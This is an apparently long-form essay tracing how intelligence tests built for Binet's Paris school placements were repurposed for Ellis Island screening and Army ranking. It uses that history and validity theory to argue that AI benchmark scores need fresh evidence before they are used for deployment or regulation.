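# From Binet's School Test to AI Benchmarks: Using a Test for Decisions It Was Not Built For

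## Binet's school test and what it means to validate a test for a use

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon published a set of short tasks for identifying Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes. Within twenty years American psychologists were using descendants of the test to rank races and nationalities, and supporters of immigration quotas and segregated schools cited the rankings. Researchers now test artificial intelligence (AI) models with benchmarks, many of which they built only to compare models with one another. Companies and governments have begun to use the scores to decide whether to release a model, whether a chatbot may advise patients, which exports to control, and how to apply a law. In both cases people use a test built for one purpose to make a different decision, and the question is what evidence they would need before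 doing so.

Binet's test is a good introduction to the vocabulary psychologists have for this question. A test's intended use is the decision, and the group of test takers, for which its makers built and checked it. Repurposing a test means using it for a different decision or group. Whether that is a mistake depends on the evidence, and Binet and Simon were fairly frank about what their own evidence covered.

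### The commission and the asylum doctors

France made primary schooling compulsory in 1882, and some of the children now required to attend could not keep up with the lessons. DicoPolHiS's *Intelligence test*, an entry in an online dictionary of the history of health, describes the debate over what to do with them. By the turn of the century, the participants agreed that these children should be taught but disagreed about where. Désiré-Magloire Bourneville, a physician and member of parliament, had organized teaching inside Bicêtre, the asylum where he worked. Binet and Simon preferred special classes in ordinary state schools. In 1904 the education ministry assigned the question to a commission under the statesman Léon Bourgeois, which had Binet and Bourneville write a questionnaire for headmasters and teachers. The answers were of little use because schools had no common way to classify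 backward children and no means of detecting them.

The choice of where to send the children partly determined who would diagnose them. In an asylum, it was the alienist, the term then used for a doctor for the insane. The commission ruled that no child should enter a special class without a pedagogical and a medical examination, but it did not specify what the examiner should ask. Binet and Simon set out to do so, according to DicoPolHiS because the commission had asked Binet to. They began by criticizing the doctors.

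Psychiatrists sorted backward children into three grades, called idiot, imbecile and *débile* in the clinical language of the time. The American psychologist Henry Goddard coined "moron" for the last. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, the English edition of their papers that Goddard published, Binet and Simon (1916) repeat the story of a child who arrived at an asylum colony with certificates from four doctors, each giving a different diagnosis: imbecile, idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate. At Bicêtre, the admissions office had sent Bourneville more than thirty patients labelled feeble-minded in four years, but only two patients had left with that label.

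The doctors' diagnoses lacked what psychologists now call reliability, the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when another examiner makes it or the same examiner repeats it on another day. Binet and Simon thought clearer terminology would not fix this, since doctors who used the same three words still disagreed about the same child. Each formed a general impression and diagnosed by instinct. As a result, nobody could tell whether special schooling worked. If different doctors wrote a child's entry and leaving certificates, any difference between the certificates might reflect the doctors' judgment rather than a change in the child. A doctor who also ran the institution might, without meaning to, rate children low when they came and high when they left. Mistakes also hurt the child, because a place in a special class, Binet and Simon wrote, "can never be a mark of distinction".

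This is a good argument, but the evidence for it is a handful of cases, and its authors had an interest in the outcome. They conceded that one colleague had perhaps exaggerated the chaos a little, and that only a statistical study would show its extent.

### Thirty tasks in twenty minutes

Binet and Simon's remedy was to give the child things to do. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) describes thirty short tasks in rising order of difficulty. The examiner saw one child at a time in a quiet room for no more than twenty minutes and gave at least ten tasks, which left about two minutes for each. In the easiest task, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In a much harder one, the child put five identical-looking boxes in order of weight, from 15 grams down to 3. Another task asked what one should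 do when a person who has given offense asks to be excused. In the hardest, the child explained the difference between esteem and affection. A practiced examiner could skip to whichever task would settle the case.

A construct is a quality that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Binet's construct was intelligence, by which he chiefly meant judgment: good sense, initiative, and the ability to adapt to circumstances. He gave memory a smaller part because he and Simon were observing a girl whose memory was far better than theirs but whom they classed as an imbecile. They cared more about absurd errors, which the examiner marked with an exclamation point, than about errors in general. Some tasks contained small traps. For example, the examiner might ask a child looking at a picture, "Where is the patapoum?" and count it as a good sign if the child answered that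 there wasn't one.

The examiner also noted whether a child failed because of ignorance of a word, bad temper, shyness or distraction, so the test still depended a good deal on the examiner's judgment. Binet acknowledged this. He warned that reading the paper was not enough to learn the method, and that anyone who wanted to use it should come and watch.

According to Minton's (1998) introduction to the 1905 paper, Binet and Simon chose the thirty tasks by gathering children aged two to twelve from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, some of them normal and some thought to be retarded, and keeping the tasks that separated the two groups. This tied the test closely to its purpose, but any errors in the existing classification could pass into the test. Part of that classification presumably came from the doctors whose diagnoses Binet had just criticized.

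### What the scale could not do

Binet and Simon attached several conditions to the test at the start of their paper. The examiner should study the child's condition "at the time and that only". They declined to say what had caused a child's backwardness, or whether it could be cured or even improved. A low result in 1905 therefore supported the claim that a child was well behind others of the same age at the time, but not that the child would always be behind, which a decision about someone's whole life would require. They also limited the scale to children of backward intelligence, setting aside unruly or unstable children, the insane, and patients whose minds were in decline.

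Binet also qualified what the numbers meant. He objected that intellectual qualities are "not superposable", meaning that they can't be laid side by side like two rods to see how much longer one is. His scale therefore ranks children but does not measure them as one measures a length. Statisticians would now call it ordinal, because it shows that one child stands above another, and by how many steps, but the steps may not be the same size. Binet added that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure". That is probably true for sorting children into two kinds of class, but a hurried reader could easily miss the caveat that the scale only ranks them.

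Binet wanted the scale to be used alongside a medical examination for physical signs and a pedagogical examination of what the child had learned at school. He trusted parents' reports least. Parents who wanted their child to stay in the regular school would insist that the child understood everything, and those who wanted a place in an institution with free board might coach the child to seem backward.

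Binet made a much bolder claim in the 1905 paper, that the scale measured "natural intelligence" apart from instruction. The examiner gave the child nothing to read or write, and Binet believed that he and Simon had "succeeded in completely disregarding the acquired information of the subject". His own notes make this hard to accept. Several tasks depend on vocabulary. One has the child find rhymes, and another asks how a poppy and blood are alike. Binet remarks in the same paper that some little Parisians had never seen a poppy. He had also met ten-year-olds in Paris who had never seen the Seine.

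"Natural" here seems to mean untaught rather than inherited, since a page earlier Binet refuses to distinguish congenital from acquired backwardness. But a psychologist who already believed that intelligence runs in families could take the word to mean inherited, and conclude that Binet had supplied a way to measure inherited intelligence.

In 1909 Binet himself complained that some recent philosophers had supported the idea that a person's intelligence is a fixed quantity that nobody can increase. He called this a brutal pessimism and said it had no basis. He argued that practice improves every mental function that anyone has measured, and that intelligence is made up of such functions. As an example, he cited a learner on the typewriter who went from 300 words an hour to 1,100 in fifty-six days. He thought that everyone has a limit but that most people have not reached theirs.

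His main evidence came from the new special classes in Paris. He gave the example of a class whose pupils enter three years behind in their schoolwork and are two years behind after one year, so they have covered two years' work in one. Had they stayed in their old classes, he wrote, they might have slipped to three and a half years behind. This evidence is weaker than Binet thought, because the three and a half years is a guess, he reports no comparison group of similar children who stayed in their old classes, and pupils selected for being far behind tend to look somewhat better on a second measurement anyway. Binet anticipated a different objection, that the classes had raised the children's instruction but not their intelligence. He answered that it would be extremely hard to separate the two and perhaps pointless to try, because the children's capacity to learn had grown. That answer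 is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1905 claim that a twenty-minute test had separated intelligence from instruction.

### Mental age and the intelligence quotient

The 1905 scale put tasks in order but did not tie them to ages. Binet and Simon did that in 1908, using results from a large sample of normal children between three and thirteen. According to Minton, they assigned a task to the six-year level if at least 75 percent of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old then had a "mental level" of eight. American translators turned this into "mental age", which suggests that all children develop through the same stages in the same order. Binet had not meant to imply this. In 1905 he had pointed out that a backward boy of fifteen who is just starting to talk is not the same as a normal child of three.

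The norm group is the set of people whose results set the standard for interpreting a score. A mental age of eight means only that the person did about as well as the eight-year-olds whom Binet and Simon happened to examine. That comparison is reasonable for a French schoolchild. An examiner can also calculate a mental age for a man who never went to school, or for a child who speaks another language, but nothing in the calculation will show that the comparison is unsound.

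Binet died in 1911. The following year the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and the American psychologist Lewis Terman, in his 1916 revision of the test, multiplied the result by 100:

IQ = 100 × (mental age ÷ actual age)

A ten-year-old with a mental age of eight has an IQ of 100 × 8/10 = 80. Mental age is divided by actual age because the same lag matters more in a younger child. A four-year-old with a mental age of two is also two years behind, but has an IQ of 50. However, dividing treats a year of mental age as the same amount of intelligence at four as at ten, like centimeters on a ruler, which Binet did not think his scale could support.

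With adults the ratio fails altogether. Performance on tests of this kind rises quickly in childhood and levels off somewhere in the teens, while actual age keeps going up. Suppose that a person reaches a mental age of 16 and stays there. At 16 the quotient is 100, at 20 it is 80, and at 40 it is 40, although the person answers every question exactly as before. Terman patched this by never dividing an adult's mental age by more than 16. Modern tests drop the ratio and compare people with others of their own age:

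IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score of the age group) ÷ standard deviation of the age group

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. A forty-year-old who scores one standard deviation below the average for that age has an IQ of 85. This number is still called a quotient, though it isn't one. It gives a person's position within a norm group, which is closer to what Binet had in mind in 1905.

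### Validation

A test can give consistent results without measuring what its users need to know. Binet described an example in 1909, from his work on children's hearing. A ticking watch is a convenient instrument because the tick is always equally loud and the examiner can mark off the distance on the floor. But schools want to know whether a child can hear the teacher. So Binet put seventeen pupils in a covered yard, ten meters from their teacher, had the teacher read out forty words, and ranked the pupils by how many they wrote down correctly. Then he ranked them by how far away they could hear the watch. The two rankings were almost unrelated. The experiment illustrates the problem, but it proves little about hearing, because it had only seventeen pupils and the teacher's voice dropped when he repeated the exercise for another group.

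Binet was doing validation, which means gathering evidence that a test score supports a particular interpretation and a particular use. In the same passage he explained the cut-off, the score at which a decision changes. If normal hearing means catching a whisper at a hundred meters, he wrote, then all of humanity is deaf, and if fifty centimeters is enough, almost nobody is. The cut-off is a convention and can't be derived from the measurements alone. It should fall where poor hearing starts to cause trouble in life, which in a school means the point at which a child at the back of the room can't follow the lesson.

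For decades psychologists commonly defined validity as a correlation. They gave the test, found an independent measure of what they cared about (the criterion), and calculated how closely the two agreed, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This works when a decent criterion exists, as when an employer wants to predict workers' output and can count it. Anxiety and intelligence can't be counted this way, and the teacher's or psychiatrist's opinion used as the criterion may be no better than the test.

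Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argued that a claim about a construct is supported in roughly the same way as a scientific theory, by deriving several predictions and testing them. Their example is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Suppose that the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Ambition now looks unlikely, and anxiety fairly safe. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named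 after, rests on a pattern of results like this one, including the near-zero correlations.

Cronbach and Meehl also used Binet's scale as an example. Psychologists first valued it because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgments, and would have thrown it out otherwise. By 1955 they trusted the test over the teachers. If three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, a psychologist believed the test and looked for what had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl compared this to the thermometer, which people first accepted because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold and later trusted over that sense.

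The comparison between intelligence tests and thermometers is fair up to a point. Regular physical laws, and eventually a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands, justified trusting the thermometer over the criterion it was first checked against. It is much less clear that trust in intelligence tests was justified to the same degree. People can come to trust a test over its criterion because evidence has built up, or just because they have got used to the test, and the two cases look alike from the outside.

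Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, brought the effects on test takers into the idea of validity in a long 1989 chapter. He treated validity as a single overall judgment about whether evidence and theory support both the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. The consequences of using a test are then part of the evidence. If a placement test sends many immigrant children to remedial mathematics, we need to know whether they are weak at mathematics or whether the word problems are testing their English. In the second case, the bad outcome has exposed a flaw in the measurement. Critics such as the testing specialist James Popham agreed that consequences matter but wanted to keep them out of the definition of validity, so that an accurate test would not become "invalid" whenever somebody put it to a bad use. The dispute is partly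 about words, and both views require anyone who proposes to use a test to consider what effects that use will have.

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, made the idea practical in 2006. He suggested writing out the whole argument that leads from a test taker's answers to a decision, then checking each step. For a child in Paris, the argument would be roughly that the examiner marked the answers correctly; that the child would have got a similar result with other tasks of the same sort, on another day, or with another examiner; that children with such results fail to follow ordinary lessons; and that such children do better in a special class than in an ordinary one. Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and strong evidence for one step does not support the next. Binet and Simon had put most of their work into the tasks and the age norms. For the last step, they had limited results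 from the special classes.

Kane's approach also shows what goes wrong when a test is repurposed. Suppose an official uses the same scale to decide whether an adult may settle in a country. The marking may be as careful as before, but the claim about lessons is irrelevant to this decision. The official needs a new claim, perhaps about the ability to earn a living, and the Paris data provide no evidence for it.

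American testing organizations have turned this reasoning into a professional rule. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), defines validity as a property of score interpretations for proposed uses. Under this definition, it is incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying for what. A developer should state how to interpret the scores and for which population. Anyone who wants to use the test in an unvalidated way must justify the new use, "collecting new evidence if necessary". For instance, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not justify using it to promote students or evaluate teachers.

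The words "if necessary" matter because existing evidence from similar tests and settings will sometimes apply to the new use. The rule allows repurposing but puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the new use, which seems right because the developer may never hear of it.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards* is still current. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee to revise it, and NCME's April program, *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), lists a session on the revision. At the last of three such sessions, AERA and NCME presented major proposed changes to the chapters on applications and asked members for their reactions.

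### Benchmarks

The *Standards* concern tests that people take, whereas AI researchers mostly test their systems with benchmarks. A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric. The dataset is a fixed collection of tasks, usually with answers that its makers have marked as correct, and the metric is a rule for turning a model's responses into a score. A simple benchmark might have a thousand questions and report the percentage that the model gets right. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) takes this definition from Raji and colleagues, who add that the dataset and metric together stand for some task or set of abilities. We can observe directly that a model answers 83 percent of the questions correctly, but the conclusion that it is good at medical reasoning is a claim about a construct and needs the kind of support that Cronbach and Meehl described.

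Benchmark developers often don't provide evidence of validity. Branford and Kraft report a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure or didn't define it, and slightly under half gave no argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless goes too far, because a lack of evidence that a benchmark is valid doesn't show that it is invalid. A benchmark with a vague name may still be useful in a laboratory where everyone knows what it contains. The finding matters when the score is used outside the laboratory by people who know only the benchmark's name.

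How much evidence one needs depends on who is using the score. Branford and Kraft borrow a list of four settings from Bordes and colleagues: developing a model, selecting one, deploying one, and researching what models can do in general. Researchers and developers need rather little evidence. To judge whether a change in training helped, for example, they only need a test on which better models tend to score higher. A mistaken conclusion wastes some of their time, and the next experiment may well correct it.

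A hospital that is choosing between two models for summarizing patient records is selecting. It too needs only a ranking, but the ranking has to be on its own records, because the order on a public benchmark may not hold there. Before deployment, the hospital must also decide whether the better model is good enough, and it can't tell that from a ranking. Binet's caveat about his scale applies here almost unchanged, since one model can rank above another even if neither can do the job. The hospital now needs a cut-off, and to set one it has to know what sort of errors the model makes, how often it makes them, and how they affect patients.

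Bordes and colleagues count regulators among the people with an interest in deployment, but regulation deserves separate treatment. A hospital that has misjudged a model can monitor the results and withdraw it, but a legislature that writes a benchmark score into a rule applies one cut-off to every developer, including developers of models built after anyone last checked what the score meant. The rule also gives all of them a reason to optimize for the score.

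## Binet's test at Ellis Island

Henry Goddard, who brought Binet's scale into wide use in the United States, directed research at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for people then called feebleminded. He came across the scale on a trip to Europe in 1908, translated it, and tried it on Vineland's residents. A 1915 article, *Need for Correlation of Binet-Simon Tests With other Tests of Doing*, lists the classes testers then used. A person with a mental age of one or two was classed as an idiot, three to eight as an imbecile, and eight to twelve as a moron. An adult who did as well as an average ten-year-old therefore counted as mentally defective.

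Binet had declined to say what caused a low score, but Goddard attributed it to heredity. His book *The Kallikak Family* (1912) followed two lines of descent from one man and argued that feeblemindedness had passed down one of them. Many readers took it as proof that intelligence, morality and criminality were hereditary, though by 1940, according to the University of Oregon's *"Feeble-Minded" Children*, critics had thoroughly discredited it. According to the University of Notre Dame's *The Hereditarian Theory of IQ*, which summarizes a hostile account by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, Goddard believed that the score captured the whole of a person's intellect, and that intellect was almost entirely inherited and could not be changed. This seems about right for his views in 1912. If he was correct, an immigration official could use a short test to learn something about a person's whole life,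 and about their children.

Immigration officials had a use for such a test because the law had excluded the mentally deficient since 1907. *Six Seconds Per Eyelid* (Birn, 1997) describes how doctors at Ellis Island had to find them among 2,000 to 5,000 arrivals a day. Goddard visited at the doctors' invitation in 1912. *The Bilingual Is Not Two Monolinguals of Same Age* (Ortiz and Cehelyk, 2023) quotes his account of trying the scale there on a young man he suspected of being defective, who scored eight. The interpreter objected, "I could not have done that when I came to this country", and Goddard reports that he and his colleagues talked him out of it. They should have listened, because the objection implied that a person could fail this test on arrival and later hold a job that required two languages.

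Alfred Reed, a physician at the station, had already made the same point more generally. GG Archives' *Scientific Medical Inspection At Ellis Island* (1912) reprints an article in which he explained that Binet's system did not apply to immigrants, because their living conditions varied too much from one people to another. Investigators were therefore testing normal illiterate adults to find a minimum standard for each group. Reed was objecting to the scale's norm group, probably not out of sympathy for immigrants, since he also wrote, as Birn reports, that they had no moral right to enter against the citizens' will.

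### The 1913 study

In the spring of 1913 two of Goddard's staff, later joined by a third, went to Ellis Island for two and a half months. Goddard published the results in the *Journal of Delinquency* in September 1917. According to *The Journal Of Delinquency*, Knowt's study notes on his paper, he said the delay was because standards for judging the results had only recently become available.

Goddard first wanted to know whether people used to working with the feebleminded could recognize them by sight. One investigator picked out 20 Italians and 19 Russians who looked defective to her, and another tested them. On the scale, 94 percent of the Italians and all of the Russians scored as feebleminded. But the results were nearly the same for Italians and Russians whom the investigators had chosen because they looked average, so the high rates were not evidence that the investigator could recognize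 feeblemindedness by sight.

Goddard used those average immigrants to study his other question, whether mental tests would work on immigrants at all. In a mailing-list post, the psychologist Palij (2007) reproduces Goddard's description of how his staff chose them. Government doctors had already removed everyone they recognized as defective, so the Vineland staff balanced this by passing over the obviously intelligent and choosing people who seemed representative of the rest. They tested most of them through interpreters and scored them on the ordinary scale, on which an adult needed a mental age of roughly eleven to count as normal.

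| Group | People chosen | Children under 12 | Classed as feebleminded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 35 | 5 | 83% |
| Hungarians | 22 | 0 | 80% |
| Italians | 50 | 2 | 79% |
| Russians | 45 | 1 | 87% |

*Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), a summary in the social-work magazine The Survey, has caused some confusion by reporting that 25 of 30 Russians, or 83 percent, were feebleminded. Without the children, the group included 30 Jews and 44 Russians, so the 25 must have been Jews. Knowt's notes list them as Jews, and Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, a textbook caption, gives the figure for Russians as 87 percent.

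Goddard had worried that the interpreters might garble the questions, but he decided that they had not. The psychologist who tested the Jewish group spoke their language, and their results were much like the other groups'. This is decent evidence that the interpreting was sound, but it doesn't show that the test's norms fitted the immigrants. Ortiz and Cehelyk explain that a norm table compares people of the same age on the assumption that they have had about the same time to pick up the language and general knowledge the test draws on. A good translation does not make that assumption true of a farm laborer who never went to school.

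Goddard noticed most of what was wrong with the test when he looked at the immigrants' failures on individual questions. Half of them couldn't draw a design from memory, and many had never held a pen or pencil. Only 40 percent could repeat six digits, but Goddard noted that the names of some digits have three syllables in Russian and Lithuanian. Only 40 percent could make a sentence using "Philadelphia", "money" and "river". Many didn't know the date, which he thought might be due to a life of drudgery or the complications of the Russian calendar.

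### Rebuilding the scale

Goddard revised the first results by keeping only the questions that 75 percent of the immigrants had passed, so as to judge them by the standards of their own group. Binet and Simon had used the same rule to assign tasks to ages, and Goddard's revision was close to what Reed had asked for. For the Jewish group, this left the questions up to the start of the nine-year level and five harder ones. Goddard made some allowance for the questions he had dropped and set the standard at a mental age of ten. More than 40 percent of the Jewish immigrants still fell short, as did 39.1 percent of all the groups combined.

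The new figure depends heavily on the scoring rule, although it looks more solid than the old one because it survived a correction. Suppose a scale has five questions, 75 percent of a group pass each one, and a person must pass all five. If the same people fail every question, 25 percent fail the scale. If failing one question is unrelated to failing another, the share who pass is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, and 76 percent fail. Either result could occur in a group with no defective members. Goddard's pass mark was more complicated than this, but it had the same weakness. Norms drawn from a group can show who did worst in it, but it takes outside evidence to show that those people are defective.

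Goddard then complained that the new standard was "too low for prospective American citizens". It left out, among others, a question that asked for definitions of common objects. Sixty percent of the immigrants had answered that question by giving the object's use, saying that a table is something to eat on or that one rides a horse, which gave him "something of a shock". Without saying so, he had moved from asking whether immigrants had a mental defect to asking whether they would make desirable citizens, and he had no evidence that a person who defines a horse by its use makes a worse citizen.

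### "Apparent absurdity"

Goddard expected his readers to find the result impossible. WGBH's *It took a eugenicist to come up with moron* (2014) quotes his answer, that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity". This is reasonable as a general rule, since many true results looked absurd at first. But a surprising result can also come from the test itself, and Goddard had good reason to suspect the test.

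When he had tried the scale on 2,000 American schoolchildren a few years earlier, it classed 2 percent of them as permanently defective. *A Study of the School Inquiry Report on Ungraded Classes* quotes that figure from a report on New York's schools. Among the immigrants, the scale gave around 80 percent, or 40 percent after his correction. Either the immigrants were at least twenty times as likely to be defective as the schoolchildren, even after doctors had removed the worst cases, or the test was measuring something else in them, such as schooling. Other evidence favored the second explanation. The immigrants had crossed an ocean, and most had presumably earned a living before they left. In fiscal year 1911, the doctors at Ellis Island certified 209 mental defectives among about 750,000 arrivals. They knew they were missing cases, but they were unlikely to have missed the roughly 300,000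 that a 40 percent rate would imply.

The cut-off was also unreliable for people born in the United States. *Social Attitudes* describes two studies from 1917, the year Goddard published. In one, the share of a hundred workhouse inmates classed as feebleminded ranged from 19 to 50 percent, depending on which of twelve standards the tester chose. In the other, the share of women in a reformatory classed as feebleminded ranged from 34 to 100 percent across nine methods then in use.

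Goddard looked for outside evidence two years after the testing, when his staff tried to trace fifty of the immigrants through the addresses they had given on arrival. They found two and heard news of three more, and all five were doing well. One was a woman with a mental age of about seven, who had worked for over a year as a chambermaid at a military academy and then in a private home. Her employers called her honest, reliable and good with children, but obstinate and slow to understand. Goddard replied that five people could not overturn his standard. He was right, if only because immigrants who had settled down were probably easier to trace. But these five cases were his only evidence of how the immigrants managed in daily life, and none of them supported his standard.

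He also had an explanation for immigrants who succeeded. Under the definition he used, from the English Royal College of Physicians, a moron might earn a living in favorable circumstances but could not compete on equal terms with normal people. He suggested that immigrants got by because they took work nobody else wanted and so never really competed. If a steady job did not count against the diagnosis, it is hard to see what evidence could have.

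### What the newspapers' readers got

Goddard warned in his paper that he was not estimating how common feeblemindedness was among immigrants as a whole or within any of the four groups. The Survey, which had permission to publish its summary on the same day, told readers in its first sentence that if you had put a hand at random on someone waiting at Ellis Island, "you would very likely have found that your choice was feebleminded". But Goddard's staff had not picked people at random, and even his corrected figure of 40 percent would not make it "very likely". The magazine included his caveat nine paragraphs later, in an article whose headline used the figure of two immigrants out of five.

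Goddard shares the blame with The Survey, because he withdrew most of his own caveat in the passage that Palij reproduces. He wrote that his staff had passed over so few superior people that the figures for immigrants in general would need to come down only "by a relatively small amount". An editor who read that far could fairly conclude that Goddard believed the rates applied to nearly everyone in the line.

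### Deportations and the doctors

The Survey also reported that deportations for feeblemindedness rose by about 350 percent in 1913 and 570 percent in 1914, compared with the average of the previous five years, and partly credited Goddard's experiment. The figures, from a Dr. Williams, are probably sound. Birn counts 1,077 people deported as idiots, imbeciles or morons in 1914. If that was a rise of 570 percent, the earlier average was about 160 a year, which is consistent with the 209 certificates of 1911.

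How much of the rise Goddard caused is unclear. His paper came out three years after it, so only the visits and his staff's example could have contributed. Meanwhile, the station's doctors were running a much bigger testing program of their own. Howard Knox, an assistant surgeon, tested 4,000 arrivals over eighteen months and found rates of feeblemindedness between zero and 21 percent. The 1,077 deportations came to roughly one arrival in a thousand, so even if Goddard influenced the doctors, they did not act on his percentages.

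Knox thought that the existing tests relied too heavily on language, according to Hektoen International (2023), and he built his own out of puzzles. Richardson's *Howard Andrew Knox* (2011) treats him as a pioneer of nonverbal testing. Knox also warned that some immigrants who looked defective turned out on examination to be normal, and the reverse, which casts doubt on Goddard's claims about recognizing defectives by sight. Though he objected to the existing tests, he was quite willing to exclude people. In a 1915 article that Scientific American has revisited, he said that the tests were meant to pick out immigrants who might become a burden to the state or have children who would.

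Knox's colleague E. K. Sprague had doubts about Knox's tests as well. Sprague found that tired and frightened people did badly on them, and that most improved markedly after a night's rest, quiet and good food. He did not want to put "a permanent stigma" on someone because of a bad crossing. He published this in the Survey in 1914, three years before the magazine ran its summary of Goddard.

### Has Goddard been misread?

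Some later writers think that Goddard's critics have treated him as carelessly as the Survey did. Econlib (2011) endorses a 1983 article by the psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein, and concludes from it that the early testers never found more than three quarters of Jews, Hungarians, Italians and Russians to be feebleminded. This is correct as a statement about whole nationalities, and textbooks that print "80 percent of the Hungarians" without mentioning that Goddard tested 22 of them deserve the criticism. But the defense is too lenient, because Goddard did class about 80 percent of the people tested as feebleminded on his first method, and he did say that the general rate would not be much lower. *Henry H. Goddard and the immigrants, 1910-1917* (Gelb, 1986) makes a different defense, which Birn describes as placing Goddard within the assumptions of his time. However, his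 contemporaries Reed and the interpreter had both seen the problem by 1912.

A better defense of Goddard is that his 1917 paper is much less hereditarian than his reputation suggests. In it he asked whether the immigrants' low scores came from heredity or deprivation, and he leaned toward deprivation, partly because only 4.5 percent of the inmates in institutions for the feebleminded had foreign parents, far fewer than one would expect if the defect were inherited. That figure was open to dispute, since Reed had put the foreign share of the country's feebleminded at 30 percent. Goddard wrote that if deprivation was the cause, there was little to fear for the immigrants' children. He wanted imbeciles deported but left open what should be done with morons, and thought the country might have work for them.

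In 1928, after the immigration quotas of 1924 had become law, Goddard went further. He told his colleagues that morons could be educated, that most of them did not need to live in institutions, and that only a small share of the people who tested at a mental age of twelve were feebleminded.

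## The US Army tests and the Immigration Act of 1924

Goddard's staff tested about 150 immigrants in 1913. Five years later, psychologists were testing hundreds of thousands of US Army recruits and recording where each man was born, which gave writers who wanted fewer immigrants much more evidence to cite. The army tests were better than Goddard's in most respects but still could not support a ranking of nationalities, and several critics had worked out why by the end of the 1920s.

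### Alpha and Beta

Robert Yerkes, who mostly studied animals, was president of the American Psychological Association when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. That summer he gathered Goddard and other testers at Vineland to write examinations for recruits, according to Stephen Jay Gould's account, quoted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests*. Yerkes (1918) wrote in *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* that the examinations were meant to select and classify men. In August, the Surgeon General accepted the methods for trial.

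Men who could read and write English took Alpha, a written examination in eight parts, including arithmetic, analogies, scrambled sentences and general information. Everyone else took Beta, which examiners explained in mime. Its seven parts, each lasting no more than three minutes, included tracing mazes, counting the cubes in a drawing, continuing rows of X's and O's, and drawing in whatever was missing from a picture, such as a pig's tail. Men who did badly on Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and men who did badly on Beta were supposed to see a psychologist one-on-one.

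The army sorted men by literacy only roughly. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that most camps counted a man as literate if he could read a newspaper and write a letter home, while some also required a minimum number of years of schooling. Camps ran short of rooms and examiners, so some men who should have taken Beta never did. The army tested about 1.7 million men, 483,469 of them with Beta.

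The result made little difference to most soldiers. The examiners gave each man a letter grade from A to D− and reported it to his commanding officer. Some officers ignored the grades, and others used them to spread high and low scorers evenly between units. According to Warne and colleagues, the army discharged 0.50 percent of the men tested, sent 0.64 percent to units that did mostly manual labor, and put 0.61 percent in battalions meant to make them fit for regular duty. It discharged nobody on the score alone. A wrong score was therefore unlikely to do much harm, because the army usually retested low scorers before acting.

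People outside the army used the results without such a second look. Yerkes and his colleague Clarence Yoakum called the group test "a dangerous method in the hands of the inexpert" and wrote that "it was not prepared for civilian use". The journalist Walter Lippmann quoted this passage in *Debunking Intelligence Experts* (1922).

### A mental age of thirteen

The Alpha and Beta tests were scored in points, which meant nothing to the public. To compare the results with earlier work, the army psychologists made tables that converted points into mental ages on the Stanford-Binet, Terman's 1916 revision of Binet's scale. Arnold-Forster notes in *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy* that the official report used this conversion to put the average white draftee's mental age at 13.08 years.

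The figure alarmed people because Terman had put the average adult's mental age at about sixteen, though he had thin evidence for it. He had based the scale up to age fourteen on about a thousand California schoolchildren, but for adults he used about 400 people who were easy to recruit: businessmen, high-school students, unemployed men on the road, and delinquent adolescents. He based his standard for the normal adult on just 62 of them, 30 businessmen and 32 high-school students over sixteen. About 60 percent of the 62 had mental ages between fifteen and seventeen, and he labelled that range "average adult".

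In 1915, testers classed an adult with a mental age between eight and twelve as a "moron". When the army converted its test scores to mental ages, nearly half of white draftees fell below the upper limit of that class, which should have cast doubt on the limit. The white supremacist historian Lothrop Stoddard instead treated the average mental age as a finding about the nation, and argued that people of superior stock should govern it.

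Lippmann answered Stoddard in the first of six articles in the *New Republic*. He wrote that saying the average adult has the mind of a fourteen-year-old was as silly as saying "that the average mile was three quarters of a mile long". A mental age is only a comparison with a norm group. If 1.7 million men do worse than Terman's 400 adults, the sensible conclusion is that the 400 were unusual.

Lippmann was right about the adult norm, but the mile comparison proves less than it seems to. The fourteen-year-old level comes from testing children, so the average adult could logically score at or below it. Terman (1922) made this point in *The Great Conspiracy*, a sarcastic reply published that December. Psychologists had also given the army tests to large groups of ordinary schoolchildren, he wrote, and the draftees averaged below the fourteen-year-olds on every test. This finding does not depend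 on the 400 adults. Terman admitted that psychologists disagreed about how to interpret it. The children may have scored higher because they were used to written exercises, whereas many draftees had left school early and years before.

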